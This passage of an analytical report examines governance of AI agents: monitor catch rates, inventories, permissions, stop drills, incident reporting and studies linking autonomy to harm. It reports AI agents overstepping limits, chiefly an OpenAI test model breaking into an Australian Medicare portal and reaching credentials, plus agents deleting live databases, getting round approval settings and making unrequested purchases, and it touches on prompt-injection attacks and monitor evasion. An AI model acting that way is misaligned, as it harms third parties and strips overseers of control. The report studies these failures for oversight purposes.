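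A rising share can still affect the other inputs. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that, although its agents rarely misbehave, a single decision could have greater consequences as automation increases. The catch rate may also fall if reviewers come under strain and approve changes more quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new bottleneck at the company, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that by August, agents directed by individual employees were working six times as many hours as those employees.

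Anthropic has published some of the missing information. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every agent action on the company's most-used internal platform before it takes effect. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system reviews records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those reach a person.

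The number of blocked actions is not enough to work out how many harmful ones got through. Assuming the monitor never blocks a harmless action, about 2,400 harmful actions got past it in August if it stops 90% of them, and about 190,000 if it stops only 10%. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the measurements, says that outside verification would require Anthropic to publish how often the monitor detects known misbehaviour and to let independent testers try to get past it. Those results would provide a catch rate, and Anthropic would then need to estimate how much damage a missed action does.

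## The governance gaps that assessments find

When the insurer estimates exposure, it assumes that the organisation's inventory is complete and its controls work. Assessors who check those assumptions look for seven common gaps. The inventory may be incomplete, or a decision may have no named owner. An agent may have wider permissions than it needs, or take actions that nobody can trace. The organisation may have no tested way to stop the agent or undo its work, report incidents late, or keep using a rating after the system has changed.

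### Audits, supervisors and surveys

The most reliable evidence on these gaps comes from auditors and supervisors, who can demand records instead of accepting a manager's description. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked several AI inventories. APRA (2026), which supervises Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, published findings from its late-2025 review of selected large firms. APRA describes how common each weakness is in words such as "few" and "many", so its findings can't be turned into percentages. It also chose large firms, which can usually afford better controls than small ones.

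Surveys do give percentages, but these need more caution. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* covers a November 2026 survey in which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The 87% said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. However, 87% of respondents also said that AI projects need faster authorisation, so some may have meant a quicker approval process, not necessarily tighter control.

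Vendors often sponsor these surveys and choose which results to publicise. The article on the Vanson Bourne survey quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI services. Help Net Security's article on an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells software that restricts what systems can reach. Both companies may benefit commercially from findings that existing controls are inadequate.

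Self-reporting can make the figures too high or too low. Managers may overstate controls they are responsible for, and they cannot report an agent they don't know about. A larger sample does not fix either problem. With 1,100 people chosen at random, the sampling error on a figure near 50% would be only about three percentage points, so the choice of respondents and the wording of the questions probably matter more. Comparing two answers from the same people is safer than relying on a single percentage.

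### An incomplete inventory

An assessor can test whether an inventory is complete by starting from a different record, since checking that every listed system exists would not reveal a missing one. For example, they can take 20 logins used by AI agents from the access system and look for each one in the inventory. Any login without an entry belongs to a deployment that the inventory missed.

Government audits show that a legal duty to keep an AI inventory does not ensure that the inventory is complete. For fiscal year 2022, the US Government Accountability Office found comprehensive information in five agencies' inventories and incomplete or inaccurate data in the other 15. Some of those 15 agencies may have listed every system but recorded some details wrongly.

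GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, was still leaving some of its AI uses out of its inventory. The IRS had listed 126 active uses as of June 2025, but GAO says 65 of them were exempt from public reporting because they were too sensitive or were research projects, so the public could see at most 61.

A second GAO report, published in May 2026, found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported its AI uses. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the agency published no inventory from 2021 through 2024. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses, all in early development.

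The evidence on companies comes mostly from surveys. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 31% of respondents said unapproved tools were in use. *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that only a quarter of organisations claimed comprehensive visibility of how employees use AI. That figure is from the software vendor Optro, which combined four surveys of audit, risk, compliance and security staff.

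Slow approval is one reason inventories are incomplete. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, describes interviews that Amazon Web Services held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still apply reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. A team that must wait a month for permission to run a two-week experiment may stop asking.

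A short registration form for low-stakes uses would remove much of the incentive to hide them. The IT department could then refuse to issue a login to any agent without an inventory number. Managers should confirm their own entries, but the risk officer should be responsible for the whole inventory because each manager sees only part of it.

### No named owner

To test whether an AI refund agent has a clear owner, an assessor can ask two managers separately who may raise its refund limit and who would switch it off on a Sunday night. If they give different names, the organisation has not settled who owns the agent. The assessor should also call the person named for Sunday night, since the listed owner may have left the company.

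APRA found that most of the firms it reviewed recognised that existing standards apply to AI, but few had put governance into practice. APRA expects clear ownership of an AI system from design to retirement. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% of respondents said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. A manager could say yes because of one confusing case, so the figure doesn't measure the share of AI systems that have no owner.

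The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, advises large organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks from both their own use of AI and attackers' use of it. That executive should be responsible for the total exposure, and the owners named in the inventory for each use. The inventory should show when an owner leaves, and if nobody replaces them within a few days, the agent's actions should require human approval again.

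An executive who wants an agent should not be the only person to decide how much freedom it gets, and a risk officer should have the power to refuse. IDM, a trade publication, reports on a survey by the technology company Insight Enterprises that included 318 Australian business decision-makers. Half of the founders, chief executives and other top executives were prepared to delegate more to AI than their current governance allows, compared with 39% of the managers below them. Their stated willingness may differ from what they have done.

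### Permissions wider than the task

An agent's login often allows more than its work requires. An assessor can check for this by comparing the login's permissions with three months of activity. If the shop's refund agent can perform 40 kinds of action and has used six, keeping the other 34 needs to be justified. Some may be needed only occasionally, such as for a report that the agent produces at the end of the year. The assessor should also try a forbidden action, such as a £5,000 refund, in a test copy of the system to check that the payment system rejects it.

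APRA found that firms' systems for managing identities and access had not yet adjusted to AI agents. Many firms lacked technical restrictions to prevent staff from using AI tools outside approved controls, and relied instead on written policy or on detecting misuse afterwards.

Most of the 1,100 security and IT decision-makers in the survey similarly thought it more important to restrict an AI system's access than to foresee every danger. But only a quarter picked a clear definition of an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, and no option was less popular. Illumio has a commercial interest in that result, but its explanation is plausible. Its executive Raghu Nandakumara told Help Net Security that organisations don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it later, once they understand it better, but rarely do.

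The remedy is an allow-list of the systems and data an agent may use and the actions it may take, enforced by software outside the agent. AWS also recommends setting limits outside the agent. The organisation can start with a narrow list, record blocked requests and add the permissions the agent needs. Temporary permissions should expire automatically. The head of information security should own the list, and the business owner should confirm that it covers the agent's work.

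### Actions that nobody can trace

Staff can investigate a mistake properly only if they can reconstruct it. To test this, an assessor can pick 20 payments at random from the shop's bank statement and ask staff to show what each customer requested, what the agent read, which model version it used and who approved the payment. The sample should come from the bank statement because the agent's log cannot show actions it failed to record.

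In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% claimed visibility but did not say they could audit every action. The 49% may be too high, since nobody asked those respondents to prove it by tracing an action.

Even if staff can trace all 20 payments, as many as 14% of payments could still be untraceable, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). To bring that figure below 1%, the assessor would need to trace 299 payments without a failure. Starting with 20 makes sense because a serious gap will usually show up quickly.

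The organisation should give each agent its own login, attach the same reference number to every step of a request, and store the logs where the agent cannot change them. The IT department can run this system, but internal audit should test it. APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly when it acts autonomously. Some teams will therefore need training or outside help first.

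### No tested way to stop or undo

An emergency switch is of little use if nobody knows how to reach it or what happens afterwards. The best test is a drill in which the assessor asks the duty manager to stop the agent, measures the time until its last action, and checks whether payments already in the queue still go out. Staff then handle the agent's work for a day and reverse a sample of its decisions in a test copy of the system.

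The time allowed for stopping an AI system should depend on how quickly losses build up. The shop's refund agent handles about 14 requests an hour, so a three-hour delay affects roughly 42 customers, whom staff could contact the next day. Knight Capital lost nearly $10 million for every minute its faulty trading software kept running. A firm with that exposure needs an automatic halt, because a person would take too long.

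Stopping an agent also stops the work it was doing. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on one AI supplier for several uses, and that few had robust contingency plans or had tested how they would replace a critical supplier. It expects firms to have credible fallbacks wherever AI supports critical operations. Optro's surveys suggest that other organisations have the same problem. Nearly 30% had never tested for failures of AI agents, such as loss of control, and only 18% had active measures to reduce the risk. Yet 58% of business leaders believed their controls were keeping pace.

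The head of information security should own the means of stopping the agent, and the duty manager should be able to use it without asking permission. The business owner should ensure that staff can still do the work by hand, which may require regular practice. A delay before irreversible actions such as permanent deletion, or a backup that the agent cannot reach, gives staff time to notice a mistake.

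### Late reporting and the Medicare portal

To test incident reporting, an organisation can send a realistic fault report to its public mailbox and time how long the report takes to reach someone who can act. It should also check how long past incidents went unnoticed, since a reporting deadline usually starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident. APRA found limited evidence that firms' contracts with AI suppliers covered incident notification, but neither APRA nor GAO measured how often organisations report AI incidents late. The best evidence of how a delay develops is a 2026 case.

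In June, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a research task during internal training and evaluation. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the task concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, and the model had difficulty finding the information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system.

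OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. Officials said the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems containing individual claims and personal information. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

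The table shows how long the news took to travel, using Australian dates. Some reports date the breach to 18 June because of the time difference.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
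| 15 September | Staff confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing past training and evaluation in response to an earlier incident, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It then took about four weeks to notify the government. It sent the notice to a Services Australia address for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours.

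The breach shows several of the gaps. The agent's task was to look up spending figures, but its access let it run instructions on someone else's server. OpenAI's records made the agent's actions traceable, and a review of billions of runs found the breach, but nobody was watching closely enough in June to stop it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). CyberMaterial reports that the national audit office had already rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective".

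The two organisations also lacked an agreed way to reach each other. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports Albanese's complaint that the notice went only to a public mailbox. OpenAI should have contacted a senior official, but Services Australia could also have arranged for someone to monitor that mailbox at all hours. An ordinary company can learn from both failures, although the agent was unusual because, according to Information Age, it lacked the typical safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

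A strict reporting deadline would have helped less than the public criticism implies. If OpenAI had notified Services Australia within 48 hours of documenting the breach, and the government had then acted as quickly as it did, the news would have reached the prime minister's office after 65 days instead of 92. Most of the remaining delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, so real-time monitoring could have saved up to 54 days, twice as much as the deadline.

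OpenAI says it has since adopted both remedies. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that an alarm now goes off if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company says it is also reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025.

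Kwon also said OpenAI had learned that it is better to report early with partial information. Early reports may be wrong, but waiting did not prevent an error here. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. By the end of the month, according to Anews, the company was saying the model had accessed them. An organisation should therefore send a short first notice and correct it as the investigation continues.

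Australia has not yet made such notices compulsory. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review in November, but the relevant one is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. Another is to protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses, which might make them more willing to report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no start date for reporting. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

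Organisations can set their own deadlines in the meantime. The shop might require staff to tell a named incident manager about any unauthorised action within an hour, and the manager to tell affected outsiders within 48 hours. The manager needs a deputy, a current contact list and the authority to send the first notice before lawyers have finished reviewing it.

### Ratings that nobody renewed

An assessor can test whether a rating is current by comparing its date with those of the latest changes to the model, tools and permissions. A rating older than any of those changes may be wrong. APRA found that change management and monitoring after deployment were weak, and that few firms continuously checked whether their models still worked as intended. Many relied on occasional sample checks, which can miss a model that deteriorates between checks.

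The risk officer should own the re-rating schedule, and engineers should not be able to release a listed change until the officer has recorded a new rating or a reason to keep the old one. The volume and workload thresholds in this table are starting points, and an organisation should tighten them for its riskiest decisions.

| Change | Why the old rating may be wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
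| New model or version | The agent may make different errors, and reviewers may trust it more | Rerun old cases before the switch; plant errors afterwards |
| New tool | The agent may reach another system or get round a limit | Try to bypass each approval in a test copy |
| Wider permission | A mistake may cost more or be harder to undo | Rescore the worst plausible mistake before granting it |
| Volume rises by a quarter | The same error rate causes more harm | Recalculate the exposure and the hours that reviewers need |
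| Reviewers are short of time for a month | They may miss more errors | Plant errors and reset the effective level |

A serious incident or near miss should also trigger a new rating. A year without any recorded change should too, since a supplier may have updated the model without telling anyone. Re-rating need not take long. Markovic describes how the bank Bradesco asks a few fixed questions, including whether a use involves personal data and whether a person must stay in the loop. Each combination of answers determines a risk level and a set of controls. This way, a manager can tell within minutes whether a change affects the controls, although someone still has to test that they work.

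AWS compares giving an agent more autonomy to putting a new employee on probation. At first the agent needs human approval to act. It gains freedom once it has proved reliable, and can lose that freedom later. The organisation should decide in advance what counts as reliable, and a long run of approvals by the usual reviewers isn't enough evidence.

Suppose the shop wants to raise its limit for unreviewed refunds from £100 to £200 and will accept an error rate of up to 2% in that range. Someone other than the usual reviewer checks 500 of the agent's proposals and finds five errors. The observed rate is 1%, but the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 2.3%. The shop should wait, because the upper end is above 2%. If the next 500 proposals also contain five errors, the upper end for all 1,000 falls to about 1.8%, and the agent qualifies for the higher limit.

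That test works for common, minor mistakes. It is much less reassuring about rare disasters, because 1,000 cases without one are still consistent with a rate of about one in 330. Before an organisation lets an agent take actions that could do severe or irreversible harm, it should also require an enforced limit on the damage and a successful drill for stopping the agent.

Lowering an agent's autonomy should take less evidence than raising it. One serious unauthorised action, a failed drill or a catch rate that has clearly fallen is enough to restrict the agent while staff investigate. If the cause turns out to be harmless, the organisation has lost some time and can restore the earlier level of autonomy.

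The shop's reviewers can properly check at most 400 proposals a month. If a manager sent them all 10,000 requests, they could not keep up, and the agent would have nearly as much autonomy as before despite the formal restriction. The manager would do better to pause refunds for the affected products or lower the agent's payment limit until the shop has enough reviewers.

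## What AI incident records say about autonomy and harm

An organisation restricts its most autonomous agents because it expects them to do the most harm. Public records of AI failures don't establish whether they do. In one registry of agent failures, 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems involve real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants, but much of that difference reflects how the failures became public. Three other recent studies of incidents are also inconclusive.

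Collections of AI incidents differ in what they include. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the OECD's definition, under which an incident must directly or indirectly harm people's health or rights, property, communities or the environment, or disrupt critical infrastructure. Other researchers also count near misses. A collection limited to harmful events cannot show how often failures turn out to be harmless, which an assessor needs to know to judge whether human review works.

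### 487 records of agent failures

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. They recorded harm as "realised" only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. For example, they count a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. They don't count a demonstration a month earlier, in which researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

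In 336 of the records, the system used generative AI and took the action itself. Kumar and colleagues gave each of these an autonomy level based on the most independent action the system took during the event.

| Level | What it means | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Works within an exchange that a user started, like Copilot in the email attack | 83 | 7 | 8% |
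| Approval-gated | Needs explicit confirmation for a consequential step | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | Takes consequential steps without approval, within a task that a user delegated, like the Replit agent | 169 | 40 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | Keeps running and acts without a person's approval, like a bot that chooses and publishes its own posts | 59 | 32 | 54% |

Kumar and colleagues reject the conclusion that autonomy levels predict harm very well, though a risk officer who saw only this table might draw it. Their breakdown of the records shows why they reject it.

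### Why the registry does not show an effect of autonomy

Each record also has a label for how the event became public. "In the wild" means a real attack or attempted attack, and a "safety failure" is an event with no attacker. A "responsible disclosure" reports a weakness in a released product. In a "research demonstration", researchers show that an attack is possible. The table gives the number of records with realised harm out of the total in each group.

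| How it became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |

Disclosures and demonstrations rarely involve harm, since researchers usually publish them to get a flaw fixed before anyone exploits it. They make up 76 of the 83 assistant records (57 of the 76 are responsible disclosures), but only 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems. Among the remaining records, which are real attacks and safety failures, 6 of the 7 for assistants involve harm, as do 30 of the 33 for fully autonomous systems. The low share of assistant records involving harm is therefore mostly due to the many assistant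 flaws that security researchers have published, and isn't evidence that an assistant is less likely to hurt someone when it fails in ordinary use.

Standardisation is a common way to adjust for a difference like this. It estimates what share of each level's records would involve harm if every level had the same mix of disclosures, demonstrations and real events. In the whole registry, 22.6% of records are in the wild, 18.9% are safety failures, 40.9% are responsible disclosures and 17.7% are demonstrations. Applying that mix to the fully autonomous column gives:

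0.226 × 17/17 + 0.189 × 13/16 + 0.409 × 1/20 + 0.177 × 1/6 ≈ 0.43

The same calculation gives 35% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems and 33% for semi-autonomous ones, so the steep rise from 8% to 54% disappears. Kumar and colleagues ran the calculation on all 487 records, including those in which the AI was only a target or a person acted on its output. They got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in order of increasing autonomy.

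These adjusted figures are too fragile to rank the levels. My 41% for approval-gated systems depends on two harmful records, one in the wild and one safety failure. If the one in the wild had been harmless, the figure would have been 19%.

Standardising could also hide a real effect. If autonomous systems do more harm in use, more of them will enter the registry through real attacks and safety failures, and giving every autonomy level the same mix of entries removes that difference. The registry therefore cannot show that autonomy is harmless either.

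The results also depend on who publishes the incident reports. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

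The registry excludes non-generative systems that rank people or determine eligibility, such as a bank's conventional credit score, so it omits many of the decisions that organisations most need to rate. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on whether any control worked, so an assessor cannot use those records to find out whether approval helps.

The registry is more useful for choosing what to test. It contains 92 safety failures, 87 of them harmful, in which an agent went wrong without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared these with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case involved instructions planted by an attacker. An organisation that relied on those tests would not learn whether its coding agent might delete a database by itself.

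### What three other studies measured

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared failures at two levels of autonomy. They selected 695 incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They rated autonomy as low if the user took part in each step, and as high if the agent led the work while the user only delegated, approved or watched. They rated 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high.

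Those counts cover only the failures that became public, so Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from them and use the two groups to study how failures differ. Someone who read the counts as risks would conclude that low autonomy is more dangerous, the opposite of what the registry seems to show.

All 12 identified failure types occurred at both low and high autonomy, but often in different forms. In one type, the AI goes beyond the user's request. At low autonomy, a student asked an image tool to make her photograph look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. At high autonomy, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The student could see the altered picture before using it, but the journalist's card had already been charged. In another high-autonomy case, a coding agent deleted a live database and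 its backups in about nine seconds. An assessor can use such cases to identify what might go wrong with an autonomous agent, but not to estimate how likely it is.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, studied a larger set of 1,901 incidents to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred. Their coding instructions also assign each incident one of the OECD's four degrees of autonomy, according to who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. However, the paper does not report how many incidents were assigned to each degree, or how well coders agreed on autonomy.

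An AI model coded the incidents. Its labels matched a human coder's on 100 incidents with a kappa of 0.92, but that figure combines several labels and could hide poor agreement on one of them. When a second AI model repeated part of the work, agreement on who had deployed the system was between 0.66 and 0.84. The released data have a column for autonomy, so another researcher could have people recheck a sample and then count the incidents at each level. The counts couldn't show that autonomy causes harm, because the set contains no harmless cases to compare with the harmful ones.

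Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined AI incidents to see whether anyone stopped the system. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 incidents, of which he kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means for agentic systems, and mostly the legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms.

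Perez also examines whether autonomy predicts that an incident was stopped, which is different from whether it predicts harm. Suppose one agent causes two harmful incidents a year and nobody stops either, while another causes 50 and staff stop half of them partway through. The first agent's incidents are stopped less often, but it causes far fewer of them. The 80% also leaves out failures that someone stopped before they did any harm, since these would not normally enter a collection of harmful incidents. Perez's findings are more useful for designing an emergency switch than for deciding which agent to put in the high-risk tier.

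The AI Incident Database has no field for automation level, according to Srivastava and Sah, who devised the expected-loss formula used for the insurer. Kumar and colleagues report that it does include a judgement of autonomy, in an optional set of labels from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Those labels also separate harm that occurred from harm that might have. Because the labels are optional, researchers who use them instead of coding autonomy themselves cannot assume that a record without an autonomy label involved little autonomy, or that the labelled records are typical.

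The studies also measure autonomy on incompatible scales. An agent that waits for approval is at the second-lowest of four levels in Kumar and colleagues' registry, but Wang and colleagues put it in their high group if it leads the work. In one case in Allmendinger and colleagues' data, Google's Gemini chatbot sent a student a threatening message. Under their rules, this case would have the highest degree of autonomy, since nobody reviewed the message before it reached the student. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, it would have low autonomy, since the student took part in every exchange. Pooling the studies without recoding them would therefore combine cases rated on different scales.

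### Why counting incidents can mislead

None of these studies has a denominator, so they can't give a failure rate. Suppose two insurers use AI to pay small claims, and a database collects the failures that become public. The figures below are invented.

| | Insurer A: a person approves each payment | Insurer B: the system pays alone |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a year | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful errors | 20 | 400 |
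| Harmful errors per 10,000 payments | 10 | 4 |
| Share of errors that become public | 5% | 10% |
| Incidents in the database | 1 | 40 |

The database contains 40 times as many incidents for the autonomous system, although its failure rate is less than half the other system's. The lower rate wouldn't prove that autonomy made the payments safer, because insurer B might give its system only the simplest claims. Nobody could calculate either rate without knowing how many payments each insurer made.

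Fully autonomous systems account for 18% of the registry's 336 records, whereas only 2% of the firms that answered the Bank of England's survey in detail had agents of the most autonomous kind. These figures cannot be meaningfully compared, because the survey covers UK financial firms, while the registry covers events in any sector and many of its records describe flaws that harmed nobody. The ninefold difference therefore does not show that full autonomy is overrepresented among failures.

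Selective reporting is just as serious. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their own securities filings, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, so most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, researchers and people who complain. Five large companies account for 76% of those incidents. Limiting the dataset to incidents involving companies with suitable filings also changed the mix, reducing malicious use from 43% of the original 9,001 incidents to 8% of the 1,901 kept.

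Reporting probably differs by autonomy level. A journalist is likely to describe a deleted database as an AI failure if an agent acted alone. If an employee approved the same command, the company may blame human error, and the event may never reach an AI incident database. However, an applicant whom a program wrongly ranks last may never learn of the error. These biases could make autonomous systems look either more dangerous or safer than they are, and the records don't show which bias is larger.

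Coders also assign the autonomy level after the harm, based on what the agent did in that event. For example, they give a high level to an agent that deleted files without asking. An assessor has to choose a level before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a developer's settings require approval for every command, but the agent finds a way round them. The assessor would have recorded low autonomy in the inventory, and a coder would later record high autonomy. The coder's label describes the failure better, but it cannot be used to test whether the assessor's rating predicted it. If the developer had refused the command, there would have been no incident to code, so approvals that work rarely appear in the data.

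The studies share many of their sources, so two studies that agree may be relying on the same news reports. Wang and colleagues use the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as do Allmendinger and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues also searched incident databases. The Replit deletion appears in both the registry and Wang and colleagues' paper.

The databases share sources, but their coverage is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of incidents with "agent" in the title and found that only six of the 30 distinct incidents appeared in both of the databases they used. They also examined 280 records that their search had left out, and 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents in the two databases alone.

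### A study that could answer the question

Srivastava and Sah set out what a convincing test would need. They leave the test itself to future research. The main requirements are:

- **Enough incidents:** more than 500, from several industries, with at least 75 from low-automation deployments. They say this would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference.
- **Reliable autonomy levels:** experts assign them instead of searching for keywords, with a kappa above 0.75.
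- **Loss sizes:** a figure for each harm, on a scale that allows comparison between, for example, money and injuries.
- **Denominators:** the population of deployments from which the incidents came.

Wang and colleagues' two coders both rated autonomy for 139 incidents. Their kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.95, well above the required 0.75. If they had assigned "low" and "high" at random, in the proportions found in the full set, they would have matched on about 55% of the incidents (0.652² + 0.348²). A kappa of 0.95 therefore means that they matched on about 98%, or all but three. With the same proportions, a kappa of 0.75 would mean about 89%.

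Wang and colleagues' coders agreed about autonomy much more than the online participants in Aiken's test, who seldom did. But the coders had only two levels to choose from, had developed the definitions themselves and could read the source reports. A study with four levels would probably produce more disagreement. Both coders also knew what had gone wrong, so hindsight could have influenced their ratings even when they agreed.

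Collecting 500 harmful incidents would not show how often failures lead to harm, because the researchers would also need data on failures that someone caught in time. Srivastava and Sah suggest getting these data from organisations' own monitoring and near-miss records. They cite aviation's mature system for confidential reports as an example of what most users of AI lack.

The researchers must then separate the effect of autonomy from other differences between deployments. A bank may automate its easiest decisions, which would make autonomy look safe, or an organisation that takes risks may both automate more and test less. Srivastava and Sah propose three ways to deal with this:

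- **A threshold:** compare cases just either side of a rule that requires human review.
- **Staggered rules:** compare places that introduced mandatory review earlier with places that did so later, before and after each change.
- **An outside influence:** find something that changes how much organisations automate but affects harm in no other way, such as a cloud AI service becoming available in a new country.

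The threshold method is the most practical for a single organisation. A large retailer with the shop's £100 limit could recheck 5,000 refunds just below it and 5,000 just above. If 2.0% of the refunds below the limit and 1.4% of those above it were wrong payments, review would seem to stop about 30% of the errors. The 95% interval for the 0.6 percentage point gap would be roughly 0.1 to 1.1. The retailer would have to check that customers weren't keeping their claims just under £100 to avoid review. The result would also be weak evidence of how well review works for a £2,000 refund.

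The outside influence is harder to find because a new cloud service, for example, might also bring a more accurate model, which would reduce harm even if organisations automated no more than before. An organisation that controls its own rules can do better by choosing at random which low-value cases a person reviews. The reviewed and unreviewed cases should then be alike in everything except the review.

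Researchers who have only public reports can still calculate how much unreported incidents might matter. Suppose 1,000 autonomous deployments have 30 reported incidents and 1,000 supervised ones have 10, a threefold difference. If up to three quarters of the incidents in each group went unreported, the autonomous group could have had 30 to 120 incidents and the supervised group 10 to 40. The autonomous group's rate could then be anywhere from 0.75 to 12 times the supervised group's, so the researchers could not tell which was higher.

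Another calculation, the E-value, shows how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to explain a result entirely. For a risk ratio RR, it is:

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A ratio of 3 gives 3 + √6, or about 5.4. An unmeasured variable, such as a careless management culture, would have to be associated with both high autonomy and harm by a factor of at least 5.4 to account for the whole threefold difference. This calculation does not correct for missing reports, so the researchers need both calculations.

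A better study would follow deployments from the start. Participating organisations would record each deployment's stated and effective autonomy levels before it began work, then log every decision, every error that someone caught and every loss. People who didn't know the autonomy level would judge how serious each harm was. If a high-autonomy and a low-autonomy group made equal numbers of decisions, about 40 to 50 harmful events across both groups would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in the rate of harm, provided the events were independent. Forty wrong refusals caused by one faulty update would not be independent, so the study would need many organisations using different models.

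## What measured failure rates say about autonomy and harm

Laboratory experiments, mileage records and the files of a US benefits agency can supply the failure rates that incident databases can't. These rates do not show harm rising steadily with autonomy. Driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers. In Michigan, however, the state withdrew 85% of the fraud findings that a computer had made alone, compared with 44% of those that also went to an investigator.

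### Experiments in which the automation fails

Psychologists test automation by giving people a task, such as controlling a simulated process, with varying amounts of help from a computer. In some experiments they then cut off the help without warning. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect more automation to improve performance while it works but to make failures worse (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*). They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

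The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the computer does more of a given function, or takes over a later function in the sequence from gathering information to carrying out an action. The table shows the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the degree of automation and each outcome. A value of 1 means that the outcome rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

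| Outcome | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
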